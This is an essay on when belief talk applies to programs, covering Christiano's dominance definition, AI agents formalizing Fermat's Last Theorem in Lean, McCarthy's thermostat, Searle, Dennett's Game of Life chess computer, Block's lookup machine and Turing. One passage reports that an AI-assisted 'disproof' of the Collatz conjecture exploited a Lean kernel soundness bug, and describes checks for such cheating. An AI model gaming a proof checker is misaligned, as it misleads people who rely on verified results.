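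If we trust a program in this way, we can also trust a new method of reasoning it designs, provided the program designed it because it had grounds to think the method would work. Christiano thinks a better-informed system could learn those grounds and judge the method for itself, without inferring its value from results.

In the random prover, step 2 chooses what to try and step 3 checks that the rule applies. Soundness depends only on step 3. If a person, a pack of cards or a neural network were used for step 2 instead, only the theorems found and the time taken to find them would change.

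Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues described DeepMind's AlphaProof in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). A neural network proposes steps, the proof assistant Lean checks them, and the network learns from the proofs that succeed. Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems, and a small program, its kernel, checks each proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

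In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They followed a simplified version of the original proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean. The human in charge gave only occasional instructions, such as asking them to finish a particular theorem soon.

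The agents worked from a shared graph of statements. They could prove a statement by assuming other, unproved ones, so much of the graph amounted to implications P→Q where P was still unproved. At 10 pm on the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement, and the rest of the proof was complete within seconds.

Even the agents were poor at predicting when they would prove a theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, records that on the morning of the fifth day their plan allowed "1–3 weeks" for the rest of one major argument. They finished it that evening. Another step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes.

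The platform checked each statement's proof separately, so two statements could each have relied on the other. The team therefore recompiled everything as one project that would fail if the theorem rested on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, also compiled and checked the code. He writes on his blog (Xena, *FLT*, 2026) that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about the theorem from the result, since he was already 99.9% sure of the proof.

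Trusting a checked proof means assuming that the checker works as designed. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that broke this assumption. According to the release notes, a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement (Lean, 2026). An AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns whole numbers, had exploited the bug, according to the developers' account quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

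One protection is to use several checkers. Programmers have written independent versions of the kernel, and disagreements between them expose bugs that one alone would miss, according to a presentation from Lean (2026). Anthropic's team ran one of these versions on the Fermat proof, and it accepted every line. Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had an agent pick out everything in the code that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the hundred or so lines it found, which only defined a convenient shortcut.

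### Which theorem has it proved?

A sound checker guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to make sure that the statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The checker would reject any proof of that statement, but it would accept a correct proof of a true statement that differs from the intended one. Buzzard counts about 38 papers, of the roughly 290 that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Anyone who ascribed the main theorem to the prover in those cases would be ascribing something it had not deduced.

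The company Axiom Math faced a harder version of this problem with the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The classification lists several infinite families of these groups and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce a version in Lean in 24 days.

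A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the formal statement. When Buzzard wrote about it on Xena, he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's agents had proved it. If a mistaken definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof should have passed. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too loose, because extra groups on the list could make the theorem easier to prove.

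### Who gets the beliefs?

Anthropic's timeline uses the language of belief throughout, describing Claude as doubting a claim, misremembering a number and seeing a shortcut. On the last evening, after another agent objected, one agent discovered that it had approved a false lemma and decided to post a correction. The agent had assumed that two maps must be equal if multiplying each by the same number gives the same result. This can fail for much the same reason that doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2 on a twelve-hour clock.

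Describing what the agent believed explains why it approved the lemma and helps predict what sort of counterexample would change its verdict. But it would have been risky to expect every agent to make the same mistake, because about two and a half hours earlier a Claude agent had started to cancel a similar map on the wrong side and caught itself.

Anthropic also uses this language about Lean, writing that people have to rewrite a proof so that Lean can "understand" it. In 1971 Dennett compared such talk to taking out a loan. A theorist who describes part of a system as receiving a message assumes that something in there can understand it, and owes an explanation of how. For Lean the explanation is easy, because "Lean doesn't understand this step" just means that the kernel's rules don't allow the step. Nobody can yet explain Claude's search in the same detail, because the neural network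 behind it has not been interpreted.

The random prover's search is also unpredictable, but nobody would ascribe beliefs to the prover on the basis of its picks. If it believes anything, it believes the lines on its list. This counts against the view that people ascribe beliefs to the opaque part of a prover and soon stop doing so for the transparent part.

Claude's search involves opinions about statements that nobody has proved yet. The agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. They also judged how hard statements would be to prove and chose their routes accordingly. These judgements serve some of the purposes that probabilities serve for Garrabrant and colleagues, and they would give us a reason to talk about Claude's beliefs even if we understood its network perfectly.

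Axiom's announcement gives its agents a smaller role, saying of the proof that "we rewrote it in Lean". Cureton, Ilin and colleagues similarly write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that "we found an issue" in a published argument for one of the theorems involved. Two companies' descriptions of their own work are weak evidence about what makes people ascribe beliefs. But both companies used large teams of AI agents, so it is hard to see how opacity could explain why one account attributes the doubts and discoveries to Claude and the other attributes them to the staff.

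## Thermostats, adding programs and file converters

In 2019, the reader who called Christiano's examples opaque asked about two transparent programs. The reader wanted to know whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition, and whether a program that converts pictures from GIF to JPEG believes that one format is better.

A programmer could explain an adding program or a file converter in a few minutes. An adding program can work through the digits from right to left, carrying 1 whenever a column comes to 10 or more. A GIF-to-JPEG converter reads the colour of every pixel, discards fine detail that people barely notice, and writes the rest in a layout that a JPEG viewer can read.

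Another commenter's example is quicksort, which is no more mysterious. It picks a number from the list, moves smaller numbers to its left and larger ones to its right, then repeats this on each side until the list is sorted. Given 6 and 5, it returns 5 and 6, so we might say it believes 5 is less than 6. But a version that sorts from largest to smallest returns 6 and 5. We could say this version has the same belief and a different goal, or that it has the same goal of putting the smallest number first but believes 6 is less than 5. Both descriptions predict the same output for every list, as with the chess engine that might want to win or to lose.

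### Beliefs that cost nothing

In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano replied that he would let an ascription procedure give a program any fixed beliefs at all. The adding program could have beliefs about the rules of addition, about which operations please God, or about which triples of numbers are beautiful. He wanted the beliefs only to define when one system is better informed than another, and fixed beliefs make almost no difference to that.

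He couldn't define "better informed" as "more accurate about everything", because no system achieves that. Even someone who learns a true fact will change his mind in the wrong direction on some questions. Christiano's definition instead takes the point of view of a third party, whom we can call the judge. One set of beliefs, 𝔼¹, *dominates* another, 𝔼², if

𝔼[X|Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X]|Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Here X is any quantity with an upper and a lower limit, such as one that is 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. 𝔼¹[X] is the first system's expected value of X, which in this example is its probability of rain. The plain 𝔼 is the judge's own expectation, and the vertical bar means "given". Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is something the judge learns about the two sets of beliefs, such as that the first system puts the chance of rain near 0.4 and the second near 0.8. The equation must hold for every such X and Φ,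 so whatever the judge learns about the two systems, he trusts the first one's estimate.

Suppose one forecaster looks only at a barometer and another looks at the barometer and a satellite picture. The judge has records of 100 days.

| Barometer | Picture | Days | Rainy days | Forecast from both | Forecast from barometer |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Falling | Cloudy | 40 | 36 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Falling | Clear | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
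| Rising | Cloudy | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rising | Clear | 40 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If the judge learns that tomorrow's forecasts are 0.4 and 0.8, he expects rain with probability 0.4. If he learns only that the barometer forecast is 0.8, the left side of the equation is 40/50 = 0.8. The right side is the average of the other forecaster's estimates on such days, (40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4)/50, which is also 0.8. The forecaster with both instruments dominates the one with only the barometer. Her rival is still sometimes closer to the truth, since it rained on four of the ten days when she said 0.4 and her rival said 0.8.

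If she loses her barometer, she no longer dominates. She says 0.16 whenever the picture is clear, because it rained on 8 of those 50 days. A judge who learns that she says 0.16 and her rival says 0.8 expects rain with probability 0.4, so her rival must know something useful that she doesn't.

Christiano also requires Φ to be "nice". It must be simple to define, and whenever it holds, a finite number of the systems' estimates, each to limited precision, must be enough to confirm it. For example, Φ can require an estimate to be near 0.4 but not exactly 0.4, which would take unlimited precision to confirm. He thinks avoiding paradoxes when X is itself about the forecasts requires at least a restriction of this kind.

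Suppose the second system is an adding program, and a procedure ascribes to it, whatever numbers it receives, a probability of 0.99 that addition pleases God. The judge knows in advance that the procedure will do this, so hearing it changes none of his expectations, and the first system only has to share the judge's view on that question. But if the procedure ascribes to the program the belief that 48,271 + 6,958 = 55,229, a judge who hasn't done the sum learns something, so the first system has to get the answer too. Christiano concludes that a program is hard to dominate only because it can "do actual work that causes its beliefs to be accurate".

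It can be right to treat two programs differently even when they print the same sum. If one adds the numbers and the other prints 55,229 because someone wrote that guess into it, the judge might trust only the first, even though the guess is right. He needs to know how the programs work to tell them apart.

The converter complicates this. It decides what detail to discard using a table of numbers that need not change from one picture to the next, so any belief it has about what people notice is fixed. With the tables in common use, the belief is still fairly accurate, because they came from experiments on human vision done before the program ran. When somebody selects a program from many candidates, Christiano suggests applying his definition to the whole process, including the selection. If we do the same here, the "program" includes the experiments, and so includes the work that produced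 its belief.

One commenter pointed out that the definition requires too much of the first system. If the judge has just thought of a random number, no other system can match his opinion about it, so no system dominates another. The commenter suggested requiring only that, once the judge has heard the first system's estimate of X, nothing else about the two systems would change his mind.

Christiano answered with roughly this example. The judge has tossed a coin and seen heads. X is the last digit of one long sum if the coin landed heads, and of another if it landed tails. Both systems have computed both sums, which end in 9 and 3, but neither has been told how the coin landed. The first system's estimate of X is therefore 6, the average of the two. If the judge learns that the heads sum ends in 9, he knows that X is 9, so he does change his mind. Christiano accepts that, on his definition,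 a system can be better informed only relative to a judge who thinks it has all the information he has.

### Three beliefs for a thermostat

John McCarthy was more selective about which beliefs to ascribe. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it.

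McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs was most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. On his view, a machine's opacity can make ascribing beliefs to it more useful, but not more legitimate.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature and off when it is a degree above. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. The paper doesn't ascribe to it any belief about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. Nor does the thermostat understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase is part of our language and not of the thermostat.

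When two ascriptions explain a machine's behavior equally well, and one contains everything in the other and more, McCarthy prefers the smaller one. He would therefore not ascribe beliefs about God to the adding program, or any beliefs to a stone.

He also required an ascription to convey information, by distinguishing the machine's present state from other states it could be in, or the machine from other machines. The thermostat's beliefs do this because it has only one at a time. An adding program would have the same belief about the rules of addition whatever it was doing, so we can't learn what it is doing now from that belief. At most, the belief distinguishes the program from others, such as one that fails to carry and gets 65 for 48 + 27. The converter's supposed preference for JPEG never changes either. This may be why the reader's questions sounded so odd. It sounds less odd to ask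 whether the adding program believes that 48,271 and 6,958 make 55,229.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he did so partly to provoke people who considered it sloppy. But he saw modest benefits in the practice. Thermostats measure temperature in many ways, but the same three beliefs describe all of them. Ascribing beliefs can also help with repairs. When it became too hot upstairs in his house, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. Another controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck.

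If someone cuts the wires between a thermostat and its furnace, McCarthy would still say the thermostat knows the room is too cold. This gives a repairer a reason to check the wires before replacing the sensor.

The benefits are larger for complicated programs, even when we have the complete code. McCarthy gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to such programs. For instance, a simulation of the program might run a billion times too slowly, and the beliefs might be closer than the code to what the designer had in mind. One of his examples is an operating system that shares one computer among many users. If the system won't run somebody's program, it may believe that the user has just had a turn or has used up his quota. A technician can often test these explanations while understanding surprisingly little about how the system works internally.

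McCarthy didn't think complexity mattered most. He observed that it is hard to ascribe any beliefs or goals to a car, even though a car is more complex than a thermostat.

### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined following written rules to answer questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know. His answers might be as good as a native speaker's, but he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

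Searle says that his car and his adding machine understand nothing because "they are not in that line of business". He holds that the adding machine's understanding is zero, not partial like his own grasp of German. In his view, people speak metaphorically when they say that the machine knows how to add but not how to divide, or that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature.

He later recalled that when he asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, McCarthy listed the three beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes the passage, in which he also says he admires McCarthy's courage.

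Searle also says we find it natural to describe tools metaphorically, as if they had purposes and knowledge, because they are extensions of our own purposes. This competes with the reader's explanation that we do so because we can't see how a machine works. Searle's example counts against that explanation, since someone who says a door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell" has just explained how it works. But Searle gives no evidence that people's purposes cause them to talk this way, and his explanation doesn't cover Dennett's electrician, who talked about what lightning wanted, because nobody built lightning as a tool.

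McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant that all machinery has beliefs, including telephones, light switches and calculators. He thought we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what somebody knows about it. For example, we can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child already knows what fooling someone means and can use this to predict what will happen.

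John McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a set with one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be awkward. He argued that a theory of belief should likewise cover the simplest cases, such as thermostats.

The candle example shows that the ascription can be useful, but Searle could accept that and still deny that the thermostat literally believes anything. McCarthy's own test of legitimacy also gives Searle some support, because "believes the room is too cold" expresses much less information about a thermostat than about a person. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, we expect her to shut the window, fetch a jumper or put up with it, depending on what else she wants and believes, whereas we expect only one signal from the thermostat.

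### A lectern at the centre of the world

Dennett worried that his definition of a believer might include everything. In *True Believers*, he pointed out that a lectern could be treated as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. We would then correctly predict that the lectern will stay where it is.

Dennett ruled out the lectern as a believer because everyone already knew it would do nothing and had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit. Such an ascription is trivial, since one could just as easily say that the lectern believed it was on the edge of a cliff and was afraid to move.

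Dennett was willing to "go along with the gag" of ascribing half a dozen beliefs to a thermostat, but he thought that even McCarthy's sort of list credited it with too much. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control box could keep the water in a tank at the right level if it were attached to a float and a pump, and with other attachments it could regulate the speed of a train. At most, it believes that something is too F or too G, and that it should do K. Its state is about a particular boiler only because somebody connected it to that one. The rows of the forecaster's table had the same problem, since they might have been about shares or playing cards.

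Suppose we give the device an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it they are cold. We teach it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. The ability to see shivering people, for example, doesn't help it fill a tank. Its internal states also play more roles, since it can reach the same conclusion by several routes and use it in several decisions. Eventually we can't imagine any other setting in which the device would work properly, and then we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett adds that other interpretations are always possible in principle. He finds no "magic moment" at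 which a thermostat becomes a real believer, and he places people very much higher on the same scale.

On Dennett's account, the content of a device's beliefs comes from its connections to the world, so giving its owner a complete manual would not change what its states were about. Opacity could still look like the source of the beliefs, because devices with richer beliefs tend to be more opaque. Adding an eye and a knowledge of geography, for example, also makes the device more complicated.

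The adding program is at the bottom of the scale. It does the same sum whether the numbers stand for sheep or pounds, so if it has beliefs about anything, they are about the numbers themselves.

### A goal for every system

Dennett had to appeal to what we already know to exclude the lectern. The theorem of McGregor and colleagues shows why rationality alone could not exclude it.

In this framework, a system receives an input from a finite list at each step and produces an output from another, possibly at random. The interpreter knows the system's *policy*, meaning how likely each output would be after any sequence of events. He imagines an environment that responds to the outputs with new inputs and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system may not be able to detect. This environment represents what the system believes about its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones,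 and success represents its goal. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in the imagined environment.

Every system has a permissible interpretation. The easiest one to construct places the system in an environment where success is equally likely whatever it does. All policies are then equally good, including a lectern's policy of doing nothing.

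If a system never acts at random, we can also interpret it so that its actual behaviour is better than any alternative. We can imagine an environment in which any departure from that behaviour permanently removes its chance of success. On this interpretation, the adding program believes that a single wrong digit would have this effect.

If a system acts at random, its behaviour can't be uniquely best. Suppose a device presses one of two buttons with equal probability, and that the left button leads to success with probability *p* and the right one with probability *q*. Its chance of success is (*p* + *q*)/2. This is as high as possible only if *p* = *q*, but then always pressing the left button would work just as well. McGregor and colleagues prove in general that a system's behaviour can be uniquely best exactly when the system never acts at random.

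The way a system revises its beliefs does not show whether it is a real believer, because even the most trivial interpretation can describe a system that revises its beliefs sensibly. By the theorem, if an interpretation is permissible before a step, a version updated by Bayes's rule is permissible afterwards. Unusually, the system must reason as though it has not yet succeeded. This makes sense because the goal is to succeed at least once, so its next action matters only if it has failed so far.

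The theorem uses only the system's behaviour, so it applies equally to transparent and opaque systems. It also explains why some interpretations are useless. We can describe an environment that penalises every departure from what the adding program does only if we already know everything the program does, so the description can't help us predict it.

McGregor and colleagues say their framework still lacks a crucial component, a way to identify the better interpretations. They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality, which means doing as well as possible with limited memory or other resources.

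They apply the framework to a version of a classic puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple form of it, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit, but the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always leaves, he takes the first exit, and if he never leaves, he misses both. If he drives on with probability *c* at each exit, his chance of taking the second is *c*(1 − *c*). This is greatest when *c* = 1/2, so a driver with no memory does best by tossing a coin at each exit, which gives him a chance of 1/4.

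We can explain the driver's behaviour by his poor memory, though the same behaviour would look aimless in a driver who remembered everything. This doesn't yet show how such limits would exclude the lectern, and McGregor and colleagues say they have only made a start.

### A machine that looks up its conversation

The transparent systems discussed so far also behave simply. But in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that works in a very simple way and can talk about anything.

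He was attacking the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it. Suppose a conversation by teletype lasts an hour. A person can type only a finite number of things in that time. The machine's programmers write a table with a sensible reply to every possible opening, then to every possible next remark, and so on, enough to cover the whole hour. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the next line.

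Nobody could build Block's machine. If the person sends 20 messages of ten words each, using a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10^600 possible sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. It would satisfy the definition of intelligence he was attacking, yet he thinks it would obviously not be intelligent.

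He accepts that intelligent beings could work differently from us. If Martians were just like us in conversation, commerce and the cinema, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds used different methods. He objects to the table because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. The program that looks up its chess endings in a tablebase raises the same doubt on a much smaller scale.

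Someone talking to Block's machine can predict its replies well by taking the intentional stance. If it has said that it is going to Paris in the spring, they can expect it to mention France when they ask about its holidays. Knowing how the machine works wouldn't help them predict better, because they couldn't search the table themselves. The stance predicts its replies so well that the machine is a believer by Dennett's 1981 definition. By Block's standard, learning about the table should convince us that the machine isn't intelligent, even though we would still predict its replies the same way.

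The result of Christiano's test depends on how much of the process we count. While running, the machine only looks up entries in a table. If we also count the programmers' work in writing that table, as we counted the experiments behind the converter, the total amount of work is enormous.

### When belief talk is idle

The table compares one belief for each system.

| System and belief | Is its method simple and known? | Does it do the work that makes the belief accurate? | Does the belief help us predict it? |
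|---|---|---|---|
| Lectern: "This is the centre of the world" | Yes | No | No |
| Converter: "JPEG is better" | Yes | No | No |
| Adding program: "The sum is 55,229" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat: "The room is too hot" | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Block's machine: "Paris is in France" | Yes | No | Yes |

The method is simple and known in every case, so that can't be why talk of beliefs adds nothing in some of them. One could object that Block's machine isn't simple once we count its table, because a simple system is one whose complete description is short. That definition fits these five cases better, but it doesn't hold generally. The random prover has a short description, yet we still can't say when it will reach a conclusion, and the long description of McCarthy's car doesn't make it any easier to find beliefs in the car.

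The amount of computation a system does also doesn't explain why attributing beliefs helps us predict some systems and not others. The adding program computes its answer, but saying that it believes the answer doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from knowing that it adds. Block's machine does almost no computation, yet we would rely on its "beliefs" to predict its replies throughout the conversation. Whether a system does the computation matters more when we ask if the belief belongs to the system or to whoever built it.

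Belief talk is idle when a plain description, such as "it adds", "it turns GIFs into JPEGs" or "it stays where it is", predicts the system's behavior just as well with no more effort. Access to a system's workings makes belief talk idle only if it provides such a description. The complete code of an operating system doesn't, which is why McCarthy's technician still asks what the system believes. A thermostat's mechanism does for a heating engineer, who can predict the candle's effect from how the sensor responds to heat. A child who doesn't understand the sensor can make the same prediction by thinking of the thermostat as something she can fool.

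## A chess computer whose every rule is known

A heating engineer doesn't need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat because its mechanism is easy to follow. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) describes a chess computer that obeys an even simpler rule, but nobody could predict what it does by applying that rule. The computer exists inside the Game of Life, a grid world that the mathematician John Conway invented.

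### One short rule

Each square cell of the grid is either on or off, and time passes in steps. To find out what a cell will do next, one counts how many of its eight neighbours are on now:

- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell will be on.
- Otherwise, the cell will be off.

Suppose three cells in a row are on and everything around them is off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next step it turns back into a row.

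This rule is the whole physics of Life. It involves no chance, and every cell is visible, so anyone looking at the grid can work out its next state with certainty.

Some groups of cells in Life behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps, although no cell ever moves. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Someone who knows this can take the design stance and predict, without checking each cell, what will happen when the two meet. The prediction will fail if stray debris gets in the way.

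One could use parts like these to build a computer that can run any program. A stream of gliders could hold its data, for instance. Dennett quotes an estimate by the writer William Poundstone that a version able to copy itself would need about 10^13 cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the grid would be about three kilometres across. Dennett imagines such a machine playing chess against itself.

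### Predicting the next move

He supposes the machine takes a few hundred thousand steps to produce a move. For 10^13 cells and 300,000 steps, an observer would have to apply the rule 3 × 10^18 times. At one cell per second, this would take about 95 billion years.

An observer who knows that the machine plays chess can predict its moves by asking what a good player would do in the same position. He first has to work out which groups of cells stand for which pieces and moves, a task Dennett compares to breaking a code. He can then predict, for example, that the machine will take a queen with a rook, and therefore that a particular stream of gliders will appear.

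He has known the machine's rule from the start, so he never faces an unknown mechanism. Until he finds the scheme, though, the mechanism is uninterpreted to him, like the forecaster's table. Afterwards he still can't calculate its output in practice, but he can predict it without doing the calculation.

Applying the rule of Life gives the state of every cell without error. Predicting the computer's moves from the intentional stance takes less calculation, but the prediction may be wrong, because the chess program may play badly or debris may break the machine in the middle of a game. The prediction is also less exact. Dennett says the intentional stance can usually rule out only about ninety percent of the legal moves, which leaves three in a position with thirty.

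In 1971, Dennett made much the same case for treating an ordinary chess computer as a player, but one could suspect that the case depended partly on the human opponent's ignorance of the electronics. In the Game of Life, every rule of the physics is known, so ignorance of the physics can't be the reason for treating the computer as a player.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett asked whether the beliefs we attribute to things describe something in the world or are only a convenience. He began with pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots. A computer printed each picture as black bars, ten dots wide and ten dots apart, and then changed some of the dots at random.

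A picture can always be sent by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no answer). If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the wrong dots is shorter, since each wrong dot takes about 10 bits to list, or about 90 in all. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 this way would take 2,250 bits, more than the picture itself, but an efficient code can reduce the total to about 730 bits. If half the dots are wrong, mentioning the bars saves nothing, even though the computer started with them.

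Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". This test depends less on the observer than his earlier reason for dismissing the lectern's beliefs. The lectern's beliefs fail this test because "it stays where it is" is a shorter description than one that includes beliefs, regardless of what anyone knew beforehand.

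However, the test doesn't obviously favour the chess player's description. The rule of Life and the starting grid together reproduce every later state exactly. Listing the starting grid takes at most 10^13 bits, while listing every cell through 300,000 steps would take 3 × 10^18 bits. The physical description therefore does extremely well on the test. The chess description is better only for someone who wants to know the moves rather than the cells and lacks the resources for the calculation.

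Dennett accepts this. He says we often want only a rough copy, and that the choice between a simple pattern with many exceptions and a complicated one with few may depend on how dangerous mistakes are and how much calculation we can do. Two people who bet on different patterns in the same data may both get rich.

Dennett applies this to two people interpreting a woman called Ella. Their predictions mostly agree but sometimes differ, for example over whether she will order steak or lobster. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can find a pattern in these errors that would help improve the theory. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett objects that the two scales never lead to different predictions,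 whereas Ella's interpreters would sometimes bet against each other.

### Martians who can calculate everything

If we talk about beliefs only because we can't do the calculation, an observer who could do it would not need to. Robert Nozick put this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict the Dow Jones index's closing value days ahead by tracking particles, without treating anyone on Wall Street as wanting or believing anything. It seems to follow that we have beliefs from our own point of view but not from theirs.

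In *True Believers*, Dennett replies that the Martians could miss a real pattern, however good their predictions are. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. They have still missed the pattern if they don't realise that the market would have reacted in much the same way had he moved his fingers differently or chosen other words, or had another broker placed the order.

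Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human being, who both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone telling someone to pick up a bottle of wine on his way home with his boss. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision.

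Dennett admits a flaw in this story, since a Martian who competes against a human already treats him as having beliefs and a wish to win. He suggests repairing the story by having the human disguise himself as a Martian. He also finds the flaw instructive, because any creature that observes, predicts and communicates has to take the intentional stance toward itself and toward anyone it hopes to learn from. The Martians must therefore have the idea of belief, even if they fail to apply it to us.

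The contest alone doesn't show that the Martian is overlooking a belief, because the Martian would be just as astonished by someone who predicted where a pinball would end up. The stockbroker is a better example. With unlimited time, the Martians could list every finger movement that would have had the same effect as the ones he made. They could replace that enormous list with "any way of ordering 500 shares" only if they understood what an order was.

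Suppose somebody builds a second computer elsewhere on the Life grid, with a different layout, and runs the same chess program on it. An observer with unlimited time could predict every cell of both machines without noticing that they were playing the same game. But he would have to talk about chess to say what the machines had in common.

On Dennett's account, Jerry Fodor thinks beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as structures in their brains. Dennett answers with another set of dot pictures. He scattered black dots most densely around five centres, then repeatedly chose a small vertical strip three dots high at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although nothing in the program specified where their edges went. Behaviour could likewise fit a neat description in terms of beliefs without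 any neat list of beliefs in the brain.

Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it. Dennett replies by contrasting the intentional stance with astrology, whose followers also see detailed patterns in human affairs, though nobody has got rich by betting on them. This is a good reply to Rorty, but it doesn't help with Ella. In her case both interpreters win their bets, and Dennett concedes that the choice between them is up to the observer.

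### Turing's two observers

Alan Turing had already written in a 1948 report that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself (quoted in Proudfoot, 2020, *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*). If we can explain and predict its behaviour, he said, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not.

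Turing then described a small experiment with three men, an idealised form of one he had carried out. A and C are rather poor chess players. B operates a "paper machine", working out its moves by following written rules with pencil and paper. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the paper machine. Turing reported that C might find it quite difficult to tell which. He also wrote that playing such a machine gave "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive".

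B knows all the rules, so he can explain every move, but he can't predict a move without working through the rules. An observer of the Life computer is in the same position on a much larger scale. Turing's remark covers someone who can both explain and predict, so we can't infer from it what B should think. The experiment didn't test this either, since Turing was interested in C's reaction.

He came closer to B's case on the radio in 1952, when he said that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" instead of thinking. On this view, understanding the steps would be enough to stop us from regarding the process as thinking, even if we couldn't predict the result.

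### Intelligence as a response

Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was saying what intelligence is, though he could also be read as describing a bias, since being tempted to imagine something usually means getting it wrong. He called intelligence an "emotional concept", which she compares to what philosophers call a response-dependent concept. On one theory of colour, for example, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On her reading, Turing thinks a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in the imitation game, where the interrogator can ask about almost anything and has to tell the computer from a human being.

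Her best evidence is the design of the game. The result depends on whether the interrogator is fooled, which would be a roundabout way to measure the computer's behaviour. If Turing had wanted to measure that, he could have given the computer a series of tasks.

Under this reading, the response of an average observer who isn't an expert on machines determines for everyone whether the computer is intelligent, so intelligence isn't relative to each observer. If the computer fools that observer, B has to accept that it is intelligent, however dull B finds its rules.

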